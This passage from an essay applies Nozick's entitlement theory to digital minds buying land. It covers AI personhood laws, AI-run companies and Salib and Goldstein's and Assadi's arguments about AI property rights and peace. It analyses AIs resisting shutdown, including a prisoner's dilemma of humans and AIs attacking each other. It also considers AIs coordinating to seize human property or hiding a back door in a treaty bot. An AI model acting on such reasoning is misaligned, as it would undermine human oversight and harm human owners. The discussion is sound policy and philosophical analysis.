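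In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick dismisses in one sentence the idea that labour might create a right only to the value it adds. He says that nobody has devised a workable scheme of this kind and that one would presumably fail for reasons similar to those that defeated George's theory, but he does not explain those reasons there. Designing a workable scheme is difficult but probably manageable, since Forrester reports that Pittsburgh had a partial land value tax for most of the twentieth century.

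The Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy* describes another libertarian reply, that the general benefits of private property already provide any compensation landowners owe. As with the proviso, this is hard to defend in the case of someone who earns a tenth of what they need to live.

A tax on land rent therefore avoids Nozick's argument about forced labour, and its defenders have a reasonable answer to his argument from ownership. But if the tax is justified because nobody made the land, the human farmer has no better claim to the rent than the digital buyer. Forrester says that all members of the community are equally entitled to natural resources, and a digital mind with moral status could well be a member. Equal division would leave humans with about half of what they need (last row of the first table). Digital minds could also argue that rent in the worked example rose from 0.5 to 2.5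 only because they arrived.

Humans would do much better if the number of claims were fixed. Suppose the land tax takes all the rent and the proceeds are split equally between one unit of humans and one unit of founding digital minds, whose copies must share their founder's payment. If the founders do not use their payments to run extra copies, humans receive 1.25 from rent and 0.1 from wages, which is more than they need. When digital minds become ten times as productive, human income rises to about 12.5. Both groups could see this as a fair bargain when they made it. Each later copy would inherit only a fraction of its founder's claim, much as the farmer's children inherit nothing from land she sold before they were born.

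## Should digital minds be allowed to own property, and would they respect human titles?

Bans on sale and taxes on digital landowners both assume that a digital mind can own property. Currently it cannot, at least in the United States. According to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), US law does not recognize AI systems as legal persons, meaning beings or organizations with rights and duties. If an AI agent earns a million dollars today, the money belongs to some human or company. No other country appears to treat an AI system as an owner either. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, but the European Union never created that status.

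Lawmakers could prevent digital minds from accumulating property simply by keeping this rule, and several US states have already written it into statute.

### The law in late 2026

Idaho was the first state to deny AI legal personhood. The Idaho Legislature's *Personhood Status* (2022) provides that artificial intelligence "shall not be granted personhood", along with animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". In 2023, the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* removed AI from the legal definition of a person. The Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognize AI personhood. Its definition of personhood includes the rights of "a person other than an individual", so it also rules out the kind corporations have. Tennessee became the fourth state in April 2026. FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page,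 *HB 849* (2025), summarizes the new law as excluding AI, algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine" from the term "person".

These laws have little immediate effect because AI systems had no such rights to lose. AI Frontiers expects them mainly to stop judges from recognizing AI personhood in future cases.

Legislators have introduced similar bills in twelve states since 2022, four of which passed them. Oklahoma's House approved one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, as The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a survey of the bills, found that the sponsors' main motives were religious belief, child safety and keeping humans accountable for harm. They don't seem to have been thinking about land prices.

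The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* deals with property most directly. It would bar AI systems from owning, controlling or holding title to any property, including land, bank accounts and digital assets. Anything an AI system generated would belong to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating the system. The bill is unlikely to become law soon. In *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*, Trau (2026) reported in November that legislators would probably miss their December deadline for regulating AI.

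### Control without title

Corporations are already legal persons, so an AI system that ran one could direct the use of the corporation's property without owning anything itself. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) cite an earlier essay that Nay co-wrote, which argues that several states have no clear legal barrier to companies run by AI agents. Starting a company may be harder. According to Government Technology, Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's secretary of state, told the state's AI commission that an AI agent probably could not form a limited liability company because of the "human touches" involved.

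Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez propose a new kind of entity, the artificial intelligence company (AIC), which Delaware would first test under supervision. *Delaware AIC* (Stan 2026) explains that an AI agent would run the company's daily affairs and could direct it to buy and sell property, take on obligations and sue. Each AIC would have one member, a human or a corporation. The AIC was still a proposal in November 2026, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn 2026). Spotlight Delaware expects legislators to see a bill in 2027.

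Suppose an AIC earns 5 percent a year on its assets, pays 1 percent to a human member and reinvests the rest. After a century it will be about 50 times as large. The AI agent has chosen every investment, but the member's heirs own the company. If they can replace the agent or close the company down, they are in the same position as anyone who owns a profitable machine. If the company's rules prevent both, they own little more than a right to the 1 percent.

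A trust could separate control from title in a similar way. The trustee would own the assets, but the terms might require the trustee to follow an AI system's instructions. Enforcement would be weak, because an AI system cannot take a dishonest trustee to court.

Cryptocurrency gives software more direct control over money. Anyone with the secret key to a wallet can spend the coins in it, because the network checks only the key. An AI agent with the sole copy of a key would control the money completely. But it could not sue a thief who copied the key, or use the coins to buy a farm and register it in its own name.

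AI Frontiers points out that the four existing bans do not address AI-run corporations. Ohio's bill would do so by barring AI systems from serving as officers, directors or managers, but a human director could still sign whatever an AI system recommended.

### Why entitlement theory cannot refuse ownership

In the worked example, the first digital minds earn 5 per unit, need 1 to keep running, and can spend the other 4 on land. Under Ohio's rule, the whole 5 would belong to the humans or companies responsible for them, so digital minds would never have savings to outbid anyone. Korinek found that humans survive in this case because machines have no property rights. The humans who controlled the AI systems might still become far richer than everyone else.

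If the digital mind has rights, however, Ohio's rule works like a 100 percent tax on its wages, paid to a private party. Nozick compared even ordinary income tax to forced labour, and the comparison is much closer here because someone else keeps everything the digital mind earns. The rule would also limit what humans can do with their own property, since a farmer, for example, could not leave her field to a digital friend.

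Declaring AI systems "nonsentient", as the Ohio bill would do, does not solve this problem. Nozick holds that individuals have rights before any state exists, so a legislature cannot remove those rights with a definition.

Nozick lets a state forbid activities that seriously endanger other people's rights if it compensates the people the ban disadvantages. In his example, a person with epilepsy who is barred from driving must receive help paying for other transport. A state could perhaps use this principle to stop a digital mind with a history of cyberattacks from owning a power station, but the principle would not justify stopping a peaceful digital mind from buying farmland, because outbidding somebody does not violate their rights.

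### What gives a being rights?

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick thinks that rationality, free will and moral agency do not fully explain why we may not use people for others' benefit. He adds the ability to form a picture of one's life as a whole and act on it. A farmer with this ability can turn down a good offer because she wants to grow old on her land. He suggests that people give their lives meaning by shaping them according to an overall plan, and that this may be why others must not interfere. He presents the idea as a conjecture that needs more work.

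Nothing in this account requires a human body. A digital mind that saves for decades to buy and protect a forest is shaping its life by a plan.

But many digital minds might not qualify. A copy that runs for ten minutes to complete a tax return and then stops forever hardly has a life to plan. If a thousand copies run at once and share their memories, it is unclear whether they have one life or a thousand. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) makes a related objection to granting personhood to frontier AI systems. It argues that personhood requires consciousness, which current neural networks are unlikely to have because of their architecture. It adds that even if these systems were conscious, their consciousness would be the wrong kind for personhood, and that their increasingly swarm-like nature makes this problem worse. This is a reasonable objection to rights for today's systems.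 It has less force against a digital mind that lives one continuous life, and it does not apply if we assume that the mind has moral status.

A developer might also design a digital mind's plan, for example by making it want nothing more than to work for the company that built it and give back its pay. Parents influence what their children want too, but they cannot test thousands of versions of a child and keep the most obedient one. In his account, Nozick does not say how much of a plan must be a person's own.

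Infants have rights although they cannot plan their lives, so rights might rest on something that all humans share and digital minds lack. Simply belonging to the human species does not seem to be the right basis, because humans would then be free to rob intelligent visitors from another planet.

Nozick later came closer to allowing a human exception in a 1983 review of a book on animal rights by the philosopher Tom Regan. He suggested that members of any species may give one another extra weight, and that lions, if they were moral agents, could not be criticized for putting other lions first. This principle could justify a farmer who sells only to humans, but confiscating a digital mind's wages would be much harder to justify this way. Digital minds could also use the principle to justify putting one another first.

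### The case from safety

Some supporters of AI property rights do not rely on moral status. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein argue that humans would be safer if highly capable AIs could make contracts, hold property and sue people who harmed them. Their argument is about AIs whose goals differ from ours, conscious or not.

Salib and Goldstein argue that current law pushes humans and AIs toward conflict. A company that owns an AI sharing 40 percent of its goals would do better to replace it with one that shares 80 percent. The AI has reason to resist, since it cannot pursue its goals after a shutdown, and its resistance gives humans more reason to shut it down. They model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does best by attacking although both would be better off at peace. The following payoffs are illustrative, with the human payoff first.

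| | AIs keep the peace | AIs attack |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Humans attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Attacking yields 5 instead of 3 against a peaceful opponent, and 1 instead of 0 against a hostile one. Each side therefore attacks, and both end up with 1.

Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help much, because it already expects humans to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein argue that promising not to shut it down doesn't work either, because humans cannot credibly commit to this as AIs become more capable. A peace treaty has the same weakness, since after a serious breach there might be nobody left to sue.

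Small contracts are easier to enforce. For example, humans could trade computing power for a cure for a disease, and both sides would gain. An AI would need property rights to keep what it earned and the right to sue anyone who damaged it. Salib and Goldstein point out that corporations already have these rights, and they think political rights such as voting are probably unnecessary.

Suppose trade is worth 0.2 a year to each side and a payoff next year counts for 95 percent of the same payoff now. All the trade to come is then worth 0.2/(1 − 0.95), or 4. With trade, mutual peace is worth 7, while attacking a peaceful partner still yields 5 and ends the trade. Each side therefore prefers peace if it expects the other to be peaceful. But attacking is still the best response to an attack, so the two sides also need a reason to trust each other.

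Both sides must also keep gaining from trade. If digital minds eventually gain only 0.05 a year from dealing with humans, future trade is worth 1 to them. Peace then gives them 4, which is less than the 5 they would get from attacking. Salib and Goldstein expect comparative advantage to keep human labour useful for longer than many people think. But if a digital mind can replace a human worker for a dollar a day, it loses at most about a dollar a day when that worker is gone.

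Humans could still trade their land, but each sale would leave them with less to offer next time. As digital minds bought more of it, they would gradually lose one reason to keep the peace, the prospect of further trade. An attacker would also have less to gain, because humans would have less property left to seize.

Salib and Goldstein also answer the worry that AIs would use their new rights to gain power. They argue that an AI with wealth has something to lose, so courts could use fines to deter it from violence or fraud, as they do with corporations.

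### Would AIs protect human titles to protect their own?

Guive Assadi gives a reason to expect digital minds to respect human titles even if human labour has no value. Alaska's wealth, not counting federal property, is about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take it, and they would easily win a war. He thinks they refrain mainly because the seizure would destroy trust in property everywhere. Texans would wonder whether they were next, and people would stop working and investing.

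AIs that owned property would have a reason to leave human owners alone, even if they felt no affection for humans. If a group of AIs seized all human land, each of them would have to worry that its own property could be seized next. Assadi writes that even an AI that cared only about paperclips might do better by working, investing and buying paperclips than by risking a revolution.

He accepts that this reasoning would fail if one AI suddenly became more powerful than everyone else combined, since it would have no other owners to fear. He gives a 5 to 10 percent chance to a "software intelligence explosion", in which AIs improve their own software faster and faster without needing more chips. He expects gradual change mainly because AI abilities are so uneven. When he wrote in January 2026, models that could solve olympiad problems still struggled to book flights, so he expected a long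 period in which AIs and humans would need each other. AIs would join the human property system during that time and be stuck with it afterwards.

The period may be shorter than he expected, given how quickly scores on the Remote Labor Index rose during 2026, although AI abilities remain uneven.

The argument also holds only if AIs coordinate imperfectly. If they could coordinate perfectly, they could take human property and trust one another not to go any further. Assadi doubts that intelligence alone would make perfect coordination possible. Even perfectly rational parties can fail to reach a deal when each has private information or cannot commit to keeping it. AIs could show one another their code, but neural networks are hard to interpret, even for AIs. They might jointly build a "treaty bot" to enforce an agreement, but one of them could hide a back door in it.

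Humans would probably coordinate less well than AIs, but Assadi does not think this alone would make them lose their property. Amazon is more sophisticated than a man selling ice cream on a beach, yet the man keeps his property because they share a legal system. The closest historical case he finds to total expropriation is Tasmania, where Europeans suddenly encountered a small population that had been isolated for thousands of years. He therefore thinks human property is most at risk if a powerful and clearly separate society of AIs appears quickly.

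### Rights for AIs only

AIs might agree to respect one another's property and take everything from humans. Assadi regards this as one of the main alternatives to the present system, but he expects coalitions to include both humans and AIs. He thinks denying AIs rights would make a split between humans and AIs more likely, because it would give all AIs a common grievance.

History suggests that people can rob one group without losing trust in property generally. Henry VIII seized the lands of England's monasteries between 1536 and 1541, and other landowners bought much of them and defended their new titles. American settlers acquired tribal land for generations while relying on one another's deeds. Assadi replies that breaking promises to the Cherokee made other tribes less willing to negotiate and worsened later wars. But settlers kept acquiring tribal land despite these setbacks.

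A seizure of human property would worry digital minds much less than a seizure of Alaska would worry Texans, because Texas is also a state, whereas no digital mind could become human. But if humans lost their land because they were slow and no longer useful, digital minds might fear that precedent, since an older one could expect newer ones to treat it the same way. Human titles would then be safest in an economy where digital minds also became obsolete while they still owned property.

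### Who would control property law?

If digital minds could change the law, they could take human property legally. Shulman and Bostrom's warning about a digital majority assumes that digital minds can vote. AI Frontiers adds that one company could create huge numbers of digital voters, and suggests that a ban on AI voting would address such risks better than a ban on all legal status. A voting ban would be compatible with the private rights that Salib and Goldstein recommend. But digital landowners without votes could still fund campaigns, and digital officials might draft the laws.

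Assadi's argument applies less strongly to small legal changes than to outright theft. Suppose a new law gives every landowner one minute to answer a boundary claim. A digital mind running at 100 times human speed would have the equivalent of an hour and forty minutes to think, while most humans would lose by default. The law would apply equally to all owners, so it need not make digital minds fear for their own land.

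Under entitlement theory, a digital majority would have no more right to do this than a human majority would to ban sales. But humans would be in a weak position to complain if they had used their own majority to decide which kinds of minds could own property.

States might also neglect humans even if nobody decided to harm them and no AI rebelled or broke the law. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments serve their citizens partly because they need citizens' taxes, work and military service. If AI systems supplied all of these, governments would have less reason to listen to people or keep them healthy and educated. Companies and cultural institutions could come to serve human interests less well for similar reasons, and each change would make the others harder to resist.

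Oil-rich countries provide some evidence of what happens when governments need their citizens less. Rulers who can live on oil revenue often depend less on taxpayers and give them less say. Norway, an important exception, was already a stable democracy when it found oil, which suggests that humans would do better to secure their political institutions before governments stop needing their work. But even with oil revenue, Norway still relied on Norwegians to staff its courts, offices and army.

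Kulveit's argument is a problem for Assadi's because owners need courts and police to enforce their titles. A government could leave every human deed in the land registry and still take ten years to hear a human's complaint that a digital neighbour had diverted her stream. Digital owners would want fast courts for their own disputes, but humans might not be able to afford them.

Even perfectly secure titles would protect only people who still owned something. The bookkeeper who sold her field will eventually run out of money. The digital mind that bought the field could respect the title of every remaining human landowner in the valley and still order her to leave, unless the proviso gave her a right to stay.
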